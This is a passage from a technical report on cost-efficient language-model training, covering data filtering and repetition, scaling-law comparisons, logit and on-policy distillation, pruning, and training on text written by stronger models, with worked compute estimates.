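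DatologyAI raised the share of non-English text from 5% to 10% and then 20% over three phases, a schedule it took from the Trinity Large project. It cites an earlier study that found no tangible benefit from introducing languages in stages. To test whether order matters for its own data, a team needs two training runs on the same text in different orders.

### Rewriting documents with a model

A team that runs short of good training text can have a language model rewrite what it has, for example as textbook passages or as questions and answers. The team can then train its new model on the same facts in different words instead of repeating the same text. But the rewriting model may add errors, drop unusual details and make everything sound alike.

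DatologyAI tested translation, a kind of rewriting, for Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens. Adding translations of randomly chosen English pages barely helped. Adding translations of pages that a quality classifier scored highly improved results by 5.1% relative to the baseline. Full curation for each language did much better than either, so rewriting doesn't replace filtering.

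Rewriting text with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per new token, half for reading the original and half for writing. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that token takes 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Rewriting therefore adds about a quarter to the compute used for each new token, and more than a quarter to the GPU time, because GPUs sustain fewer operations per second when generating text than when training.

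### What the published savings amount to

Zhao and colleagues report that their largest model, with 949 million parameters, matched or beat Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests. It had read 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7% of Qwen's 36 trillion. The scores of the finished models are mixed:

| Test | MobileLLM-R1 950M | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 74.0 | 73.0 |
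| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 19.9 | 14.9 |

Before post-training, Qwen3-0.6B also scored higher on MMLU, by 52.4 to 47.4. MobileLLM-R1 trained on 11.7% as many tokens as Qwen but has 59% more parameters, so it used about 19% as much compute. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was its teacher during mid-training, and the last mid-training phase included training questions from several benchmarks, including GSM8K. Curation took another 6,800 GPU-hours, 15% of the project's total. Qwen's corpus also covers 119 languages, most of which don't help on these tests.

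In a fairer comparison from the same paper, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model and OLMo 2 1B, an open model that has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, on the same reasoning examples. Their model then scored 57.8 on MATH and OLMo 2 1B scored 53.0. The published versions score 74.0 and 19.2, so most of that lead came from post-training.

DatologyAI claims a compute saving of 4 to 10 times. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, beat Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B on multilingual tests, and its 8-billion-parameter model beat SmolLM3. These comparisons put large models trained on modest amounts of text against small models that their developers deliberately trained far past the Chinchilla ratio. The refitted scaling law gives a rough idea of what would happen if everyone's text were equally good:

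| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 2.15 |
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2.18 |
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 2.08 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2.10 |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 0.95 billion | 4.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.23 |
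| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.27 |
| DCLM 7B | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.02 |

In the first three pairs, the model with less compute should win anyway because it has more parameters, so most of the saving could come from model size alone. Only DCLM came close to a model that should have been clearly better. However, the formula is extrapolated a long way at such ratios and does not account for languages. DatologyAI's model had only 78 billion tokens of text from its multilingual pipeline, against more than a trillion for SmolLM3, so its curation probably reduced the amount of multilingual text needed. But more than 8 trillion tokens of the 20-trillion-token corpus were synthetic.

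DatologyAI's controlled experiments are better evidence. For each of the 13 languages, the company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half of them English, and changed only the data. The baseline was a random sample of DCLM and FineWeb2, which other teams had already filtered. Curating only the English half improved scores in the other language by 3.9% on average, and curating both halves improved them by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so 16.9% raises a score of 40 to about 47. The results show that language-specific curation works at this scale, but they don't give a compute-equivalent gain. DatologyAI sells data curation, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

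### Repeating text

A strict filter can leave less text than the budget can pay for, and then the model has to read the same documents again. A second pass still teaches it something, because it didn't absorb everything the first time. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text. Later passes add less and less. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites the result but limits it to the models and data that Muennighoff and colleagues tested. Their fitted rule is

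effective tokens = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over U are worth 3.7U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4U.

Suppose a team has 10 trillion tokens of web text. A filter that keeps 2% leaves 200 billion, so a budget of 800 billion tokens already means four passes. The looser RefinedWeb recipe would leave 1.3 trillion. The table shows the effective tokens from each:

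| Training budget | 2% filter | 13% filter | How much better the strict text must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 billion tokens | 90 billion | 90 billion | Any amount |
| 800 billion tokens | 745 billion (4 passes) | 800 billion | 1.07 times |
| 9 trillion tokens | 3.1 trillion (45 passes) | 7.7 trillion (6.9 passes) | 2.5 times |

For a balanced model, $5,000 pays for training on 90 billion tokens and $50 million pays for 9 trillion. At $5,000, the strict filter is the better choice if its text is even slightly more valuable per token than the looser filter's. At $50 million, its text must be two and a half times as valuable, and the looser filter may well be better.

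English is unusual because the full archive is so large. Keeping 2% of its 240 trillion tokens leaves about 5 trillion, so even the $50 million run would need only two passes. Text in other languages runs out much sooner. FineWeb2, which DatologyAI used for its non-English text, has 25 billion tokens of Hindi, so four passes provide 100 billion. A balanced Hindi-only model would reach that limit on a budget of about $6,000.

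Repetition also makes small tests of the data mix misleading. If a tenth of a full run of 8 billion tokens comes from a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, the model is trained on each article about seven times. A trial with the same mix but a sixteenth of the tokens uses less than half of the set and repeats none of it. The articles look more valuable in the trial than they will be in the full run, so the team gives them too large a share.

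*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) tested shrinking the good source by the same factor as the run, so that the number of passes over it stays the same. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, an ordinary trial at a sixteenth of the full length missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points. Shrinking the source reduced the error to 10 points. At 30 million parameters, however, it made the single-trial forecast worse. At most other sizes, extrapolating from several ordinary trials of increasing length worked just as well, though those trials used 19% to 94% of the tokens of the full run. The paper also measured success only on held-out text from the good source, so its best mix may not be best for a general model.

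### When filtering stops paying

Mohri and colleagues studied training when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. They couldn't train on all of Common Crawl repeatedly, so they drew a random pool of 670 million tokens and filtered it with each of the five filters from the first table. They trained models from 15 million parameters upwards on the whole pool and on each filtered version, for between a fraction of a pass and very many passes. Each combination was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. They compared the average loss on three sets of held-out text: a cleaned web corpus, FineWeb-Edu and synthetic textbooks.

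At low compute, the unfiltered pool was the worst choice. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on it as on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters also did better on the filtered versions at first, but those runs stopped improving as they ran out of new data, and training on the unfiltered pool then gave better results than all five. The larger the model, the fewer training steps this took. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss, 3.37. Scores on simple benchmarks were noisier but followed a similar pattern.

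DCLM-Baseline is at a disadvantage here, since 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb recipe leaves from the pool, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

The researchers also deliberately added junk text to the training data. Random strings of letters hurt small models, but hurt larger ones less. Web documents with their words in random order helped the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens, in every amount tested except the largest, which was eight times the size of the pool. A scrambled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words are related.

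A simple calculation in the paper suggests why model size matters. It uses a linear network that can hold r independent patterns and must learn k unrelated tasks, some of them junk. If r is at least k, the junk does not interfere with the useful tasks. If r is smaller, the network cannot learn every task, and junk can displace useful ones. A small model is in the second situation, so filtering out junk leaves more of its capacity for useful tasks.

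A model will, however, learn a false statement that appears often in its training data, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France. Mohri and colleagues used a language model to check web documents related to MMLU questions in four subjects and found that documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

Mohri and colleagues estimated that training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive would take about 10³⁰ FLOP to beat training on a filtered version. They extrapolated from smaller experiments. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb recipe after about one pass over a 670-million-token pool, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. The training tokens needed thus rose from under a billion to 100 billion while the pool grew 15-fold. For an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered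 text did not overtake the recipe with the largest pool. Extending the trend to the full archive gave about the same compute estimate whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the data.

The two methods agree on the compute, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they describe models that differ tenfold in size. At 10³⁰ FLOP, training on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the archive. Training for four passes implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

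The estimate also extrapolates to an archive 24,000 times the size of the largest pool tested, and no run took more than three days on one eight-GPU server, or roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The required compute seems to grow with about the square of the pool size. If that exponent is off by 10%, the threshold moves about tenfold in either direction. The small pools also contain fewer duplicates than the full archive, and the experiments left out mixtures of experts, post-training, and changes in the data mix during training. Rewriting the filtered text would let models learn more from it, which could raise the threshold.

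The evidence supports the direction of this effect much better than it supports the threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP. A run of that size would use 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's and cost about $2 trillion at current rental prices. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, frontier developers would reach it around 2030. They should find looser filters worthwhile before then, because the text that passes the strictest filters runs out first. A developer with a $50 million budget can afford only 1/40,000 of that compute and should filter English web text strictly. Filtering is therefore one of the few techniques that favour smaller developers, although large developers also filter the text for their small models.

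### Using compute to stretch scarce text

Some teams have more compute than text, usually because they work in a small language or a narrow field. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of web text. After too many passes, the loss on new text began to rise because the model was memorizing its training documents. The repetition formula can't show this rise because its predicted loss always falls with more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues knew of this discrepancy and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

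The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorization by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best settings here were between 0.8 and 3.2. With them, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.1 times as much text. The second remedy was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models together did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models.

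Training the five models for 16 passes each takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute needed to train a Chinchilla-balanced model on one pass through the same 200 million tokens. Running the ensemble also takes five times as much compute as running one of its members, although Kim and colleagues kept 83% of the benefit of a different ensemble by training a single small model on text which that ensemble generated.

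The NanoGPT Slowrun is a contest in which entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and almost unlimited compute, and try to reach the lowest loss. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from Q Labs, the company behind the contest. The program trains a 1.8-billion-parameter model, raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles and saving a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy is trained partly on the predictions of the one before. The program then combines the copies' predictions, using held-out text to set the weight of each.

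| Method | Total passes | Loss | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| q0, longer run | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

Compute can replace new text in this way, but very inefficiently. A model of the same size could train once on 12.9 times as much new text with about 1/74 of the compute of the longest run. Using the resulting ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every copy must process every token. The best 256-pass result used 128 copies, though 16 did almost as well.

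At ordinary numbers of passes over the data, training one model works better than splitting the compute budget between several. With four passes in total, Mandal and colleagues got a loss of 3.69 from four models trained for one pass each and 3.37 from one model trained for all four. Averaging four copies of the model saved during the last pass of a single run lowered the loss to 3.33 without extra training.

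The result closest to a smaller developer's situation comes from continued pretraining. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and with standard settings it averaged 30.6% on three mathematics tests. A smaller batch size, meaning fewer tokens between parameter updates, raised the average to 34.5%, and repeating the text raised it to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6%, slightly more than the 39.2% that one model reached with standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't use the smaller batch size, which alone accounted for almost four of the ten points gained.

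## Distilling from a teacher whose probabilities are available

Distillation changes how much a model learns from each of the tokens selected by filtering and mixing. A stronger model, the teacher, supplies the training signal for the model being trained, the student. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token. This requires those probabilities, so the teacher has to be an open-weight model or one that the team trained itself. Companies that sell access to their best models usually return only text, and training on text alone is a different method.

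### What the probabilities add

Suppose a document contains the words "She drank a cup of hot tea", and a model has to predict the last word from a vocabulary of only three tokens. The model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = e^(z_a/τ) / Σ e^(z_b/τ).

The sum runs over all tokens b. The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher value moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. The table shows a teacher's predictions and how one training step would change an untrained student that gives each token a probability of one third. The step changes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

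| Next token | Teacher's logit | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 2 | Push from the text alone | Push from the teacher, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 4 | 72.1% | 57.4% | +0.67 | +0.39 |
| coffee | 3 | 26.5% | 34.8% | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| gravel | 0 | 1.3% | 7.8% | −0.33 | −0.32 |

Ordinary training uses only the word "tea" as the target, so it penalizes "coffee" as much as "gravel". Training on the teacher's probabilities leaves the student's probability for "coffee" almost unchanged. A student without a teacher would eventually learn the same thing, but it would need many other documents in which people drink hot coffee.

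The full loss combines both signals:

L = −(1 − λ) ln q(actual token) − λτ² Σ p(a) ln q(a).

Here q is the student's distribution and λ is the weight on the teacher. In the second term, both distributions use temperature τ. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that softened distributions produce. The second term is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. At τ = 1, the sum exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

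Early work on distillation used high temperatures because image classifiers put nearly all their probability on one label. But in language, many continuations are reasonable, and the teacher's ordinary probabilities already show this. In the Apple study *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at 1. The weight λ made little difference above 0.5, unless the teacher was weak.

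### The tokenizer and the bill

The teacher's probabilities refer to the tokens in its own vocabulary. If it splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" while the student splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", the two models predict different tokens at different points in the text. Approximate conversions exist, but the simple method needs a shared tokenizer. Sharing the teacher's tokenizer can be awkward for a small student, because a large vocabulary takes up much of its parameter count. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens with 2,048 numbers for each takes 307 million parameters, nearly a third of a 1-billion-parameter model.

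Running the teacher also takes compute. Training a 1-billion-parameter student takes 6 billion operations per token, and a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter teacher adds 16 billion. The total is 22 billion, so a developer could use the same compute to train the student without a teacher on 3.7 times as many tokens.

A team that plans several runs on the same text can compute the teacher's outputs once and store them. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that storing all the probabilities for a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens takes 129 kilobytes per token of text, or 2.6 petabytes for 20 billion tokens. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position, at 4 bytes each, cuts this to about 10 terabytes. On its own, this truncation raised the student's loss by 0.11, more than distillation usually lowers it. Giving the actual next token 30% of the weight brought the loss back to within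 0.01 of full distillation.

### Apple's distillation scaling law

Before 2025, the evidence on distillation during pretraining was contradictory. Google's Gemma models and Apple's own models had benefited from it, while another group reported worse models than ordinary training produced. Busbridge and colleagues therefore trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of experiments they held the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data. In another they fixed the student and varied the teacher. In total they fitted a law to 697 distillation runs:

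L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c) × [1 + (L_T/(d L₀))^(1/f)]^(−kf) × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g.

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The last bracket resembles the Chinchilla formula. The square bracket depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student and makes the law behave differently on either side of a threshold. The law fits the measurements to within about 1%.

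The teacher's size and training data don't appear in the formula. They affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

The published constants make it possible to work through an example. Take a 1-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 160 billion tokens, which has a loss of 2.00 by the study's formula for ordinary training. (These losses aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the text and tokenizer differ.)

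| Student's training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, distillation | Tokens that ordinary training needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 | 58 billion |
| 200 billion | 2.20 | 2.18 | 330 billion |
| 2 trillion | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.1 trillion |

The benefit disappears on long runs because distillation only helps a model reach the performance limit for its size sooner, and ordinary training reaches the same limit with enough text. Larger students take longer to reach their limit, so distillation keeps helping them up to a larger compute budget.

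In the first row, distilling on 20 billion tokens works as well as ordinary training on 58 billion, but running the teacher raises the compute to that of ordinary training on 73 billion. The team would therefore do better without distillation, unless at least two training runs share the teacher's stored outputs. With 200 billion tokens, at least five runs would have to share them.

A better choice is a smaller teacher that someone else has trained for a long time. By the same formulas, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens also has a loss of 2.00, so it should teach just as well while taking a quarter of the compute to run. Distillation then takes 10 billion operations per token instead of 22 billion, which brings it down to 1.7 times the compute of ordinary training. The extra compute is worthwhile until the student has read about 200 tokens per parameter. This calculation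 extrapolates well beyond the training lengths in the study, but many open-weight models are small and have been trained for a long time.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is worthwhile only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that grows with the student's size. A team that has to train a teacher for a single student would get a better student by spending all the compute on ordinary training. The researchers also suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, but they didn't test this.

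### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A better teacher usually helps up to a point, after which the student gets worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. For the student in the first row of the table, the formula predicts the lowest loss, 2.25, with a teacher whose loss is about 1.7. With a teacher at 1.4, the student's predicted loss rises to 2.35, almost as high as without a teacher. Both teachers are stronger than any in the experiments, but Busbridge and colleagues also observed the effect in some of the pairs they trained.

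A simple mathematical model may explain why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In the model, the teacher and student each build their predictions from a list of patterns, and the teacher's list is longer. The overall size of the teacher's predictions is limited, so the more weight it puts on patterns the student can't represent, the less it has for patterns the student can. The student copies these weakened patterns and does worse than it would with a teacher more like itself. A teacher can become too strong by being trained longer as well as by being larger.

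Weak teachers can also be useful. In the Apple experiments, some students larger than their teachers reached a lower loss than the teachers, but with enough tokens their loss returned to the teacher's level. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work by Lu and Liu in which small or barely trained teachers improved larger students, while stronger teachers brought no further gain or reversed it. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), the Apple study is limited because it tied its teachers to a fixed distribution of budgets.

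Apple's scaling law also predicts only loss on web text. Most of the models scored near chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so the study can't show how distillation during pretraining affects reasoning.

### Pruning a large model and restoring it

A team can create a student by pruning the teacher instead of training a new model from random parameters. The team first runs a small sample of text through the teacher to measure how much each part contributes. Width pruning then removes the least important units within every layer, while depth pruning removes whole layers. The pruned model predicts badly at first, so the team trains it by logit distillation, with the original model as the teacher. The two models share a tokenizer because the student was made from the teacher.

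Nvidia developed this approach in its Minitron project. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues reported that deriving 8- and 4-billion-parameter models from a 15-billion-parameter one took up to 40 times fewer training tokens per model than training them from scratch. For the whole family, including the original, compute fell only 1.8-fold. A smaller developer that starts from a free open-weight model doesn't have to train the original, so the larger figure fits its situation better, although it leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher.

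Nvidia later cut Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters. *UniComp* (2026) reports that the training used 100 billion tokens to adapt the teacher to Nvidia's own text, then 94 billion tokens for distillation. At 48 billion operations per token for the adaptation and 40 billion for the distillation, the total is 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $17,500 at the rental rate used so far.

*Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruned models with models of the same size trained from scratch. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens averaged 46.8% on a set of simple benchmarks, while a model pruned from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion and retrained on the same number of tokens averaged 63.3%. With 30 billion tokens, the scores were 55.5% and 69.4%, so the gap narrowed from 16.5 points to 13.9. The larger model had already been trained on 200 billion tokens before pruning,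 so the comparison favours pruning for a team that gets the larger model for free.

A pruned model can do well on simple benchmarks and still be much worse at math and programming. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested Nvidia's depth-pruned version of Llama 3.1, which has half the original layers. Even after the 94 billion tokens of distillation, it kept only 49% of the original's score on GSM8K, a math test, and 34% on MBPP+, a programming test. The tested version hadn't had the further post-training that Nvidia's full recipe includes. The width-pruned version reached a lower loss than the depth-pruned one with the same number of tokens, so width pruning is the safer choice.

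Nvidia has since reduced the training needed even further. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model so that smaller models can be extracted from it without more training. Training the whole family took 110 billion tokens, 7 times fewer than compressing the models one after another and 360 times fewer than training them from scratch. The last figure implies a baseline of about 40 trillion tokens. A smaller developer would use far fewer than that, so it is unlikely to save 360-fold.

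### On-policy distillation

In the methods described so far, the student learns from text written by people or other models. When it answers a question, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. A teacher's worked solutions rarely contain the student's mistakes, so they don't show how to recover from them. One error puts the student in an unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading the student into an unfamiliar situation, it has less than a 1% chance of completing a 5,000-token answer without entering one.

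On-policy distillation trains the student on its own output. Each step works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a score of ln p − ln q, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's.
4. The training program makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

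In the earlier example, the untrained student would get +0.77 for writing "tea", −0.23 for "coffee" and −3.2 for "gravel". The reverse KL divergence is the negative of this score, averaged over the student's own choices. Ordinary logit distillation penalizes the student for missing words to which the teacher gives high probability, while the reverse version penalizes it for writing words to which the teacher gives low probability, so a small student can settle on one good way of answering. The reverse version suits post-training better than pretraining, where Busbridge and colleagues got a loss of 2.42 with the ordinary version and 2.70 with the reverse.

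Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole answer, while the teacher's scores show where the answer went wrong.

In October 2025, *On-Policy Distillation*, from the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab, brought the method to wide attention. The company first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples written by a larger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. These steps took 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, counting the teacher as a 32-billion-parameter model. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times as much if the team also had to generate the examples. This estimate is an extrapolation that assumes the score keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of examples, up to 2 million.

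The Qwen team had published a comparison of on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the same test. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. These figures don't include the compute used to make the teacher good at mathematics. Once someone has spent the compute to develop a skill in a teacher, distillation can pass it on with little more, which benefits developers behind the frontier.

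The teacher can also be an earlier copy of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat examples. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction score to 83% and the document score to 41%. A team that continues someone else's pretraining can use this method to recover abilities the model lost.

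### Several teachers, and a cheaper rival

Training one model to be good at everything by reinforcement learning is hard because gains in one field can undo gains in another. In 2026, many developers instead trained a separate specialist for each field and distilled them all into one student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models made this way, and reports that the teachers are usually the same size as the student.

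Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested the method at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it as specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student started from the same fine-tuned model and generated its own answers, and the specialist in each prompt's field scored them. On a scale where 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 is the specialists', the student reached 0.94. Joint reinforcement learning on all three fields reached 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' answers 0.82, and averaging the specialists' parameters 0.33.

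Adding specialist teachers doesn't increase the compute needed for scoring, since only one teacher scores each answer, but it does complicate the hardware setup. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping twelve 250-billion-parameter teachers in ordinary memory and moving one at a time onto the GPUs.

The Xiaomi experiment that matters most for a small team replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger outside model. The overall score fell to 0.60, and the student was worse at mathematics on average than before training. Training collapsed with a different version of the loss. The initial divergence between student and teacher was 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist, so the new teacher gave low probability to much of what the student wrote.

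A strong teacher therefore isn't enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the models must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student. Thinking Machines Lab's student had already trained on 400,000 examples generated by a model similar to its teacher, which probably helped. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes a test that takes little compute, in which the student generates some text and developers measure how often the two models' most likely next tokens overlap.

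Researchers now disagree about whether on-policy training is worth the extra compute. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) compared it with fine-tuning on the teachers' successful answers in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, using four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and choosing the learning rate separately for each method. With specialists of the same size as the student, all the methods recovered nearly the same share of the teachers' gains, 97% to 99% for the largest model. On-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours on one set of tasks and 416 on another, while fine-tuning took 26 and 18, not counting the GPU-hours used once to generate the teachers' answers. Most of the extra time was spent generating text with the student.

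Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy training. After they adjusted the fine-tuning settings and removed wrong answers from the fine-tuning data, on-policy training's advantage shrank in every case. The learning rate alone could change the fine-tuning result by 11 points, so the 0.82 in the Xiaomi study may understate what fine-tuning can do. But the Xiaomi study used a larger model and long software tasks, which Xie and colleagues didn't test.

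Merging the specialists' parameters takes even less compute. Careful merging takes minutes on an ordinary processor. It recovered 99% of the gains at 8 billion parameters, but only 87% at 1.7 billion. A merged model can also be a better starting point for distillation. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a merge closed 67% of the gap to the teachers, and distillation then recovered some of the rest. Kim, Jang and colleagues warn in *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) that a good benchmark score doesn't reliably identify the best starting point.

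Few small teams have several specialists to combine. A single student with a larger teacher is more typical, and there the methods differ much more. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter specialists, first on a mix of mathematics, instruction following and database queries, then on three tasks that require many steps of action:

| Method | Gain recovered, mixed tasks | Change on other tests (points) | Gain recovered, multi-step tasks | Change on other tests (points) |
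|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teachers' answers | 92.5% | −9.2 | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| Logit distillation on the same answers | 88.6% | −8.4 | 93.0% | −11.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.4% | −2.3 | 73.3% | −3.3 |

Fine-tuning transfers more of the skill but damages the student's other abilities. On-policy distillation does less damage because it trains on text the student was already likely to produce, which also means it moves the student less far towards the teacher.

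### A rule for one student and one open-weight teacher

A team with one student to train and one open-weight teacher can decide in this order:

1. Check the tokenizer. If the student can't use the teacher's, train on text that the teacher writes instead.
2. If the teacher's design is acceptable and the target is about half its size, prune its width and restore it by distillation. Test reasoning and code on a trial version before paying for the full run.
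3. If the student needs a new design, work out the extra cost. With S parameters in the student and T in the teacher, distillation takes 1 + T/(3S) times the compute of ordinary training per token. Train the student with and without the teacher at small scale, and distill only if ordinary training would need more than that many times the tokens to catch up. Among teachers with similar losses, use the smallest.
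4. For post-training, start by fine-tuning on teacher answers that pass a correctness check, and try several learning rates. If the student then fails on long answers or has lost other abilities, measure the token overlap. If the overlap is high, add a short on-policy run with the teacher to improve long answers, or with the student's earlier version to restore lost abilities. If the overlap is low, more fine-tuning on the teacher's answers has to come first.

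## Training on text written by stronger models

In output distillation, a team has a stronger model write text, then trains a student model on that text with ordinary next-token prediction. The team doesn't need access to the stronger model's probabilities or tokenizer.

Each answer is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher in the hot-drink example finished the sentence a hundred times, it would write "tea" about 72 times and "coffee" 26 or 27 times. A student trained on all hundred sentences would learn nearly the same preferences. This is because the average of −ln q over many sampled tokens approaches −Σ p(a) ln q(a), the teacher's term in the logit-distillation loss at τ = 1. A student that sees only one of the sentences gets a much noisier signal. But the team can use any teacher that produces text, and it stores about 4 bytes per token instead of the 512 needed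 for the 128 most likely tokens.

### From questions to a trained student

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions in the target fields, preferably with known answers, and remove any that overlap with the tests.
2. Have the teacher write out its reasoning and an answer to each question, once or several times.
3. Discard broken text and wrong answers, and keep a range of topics and difficulty.
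4. Fine-tune the student on what remains.
5. Test the student on the target tasks and on unrelated ones, such as factual recall and instruction following, and compare it with the model from before training.

A trial run costs little. Suppose a team has 31,600 questions and each answer is 10,000 tokens long, for a total of 316 million tokens. Generating the answers with a 32-billion-parameter teacher takes 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training a 7-billion-parameter student on them once takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the rates used so far, that comes to $41 and $27, though generating the answers may cost several times more in practice. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that collecting good questions is often the hardest part.

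### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

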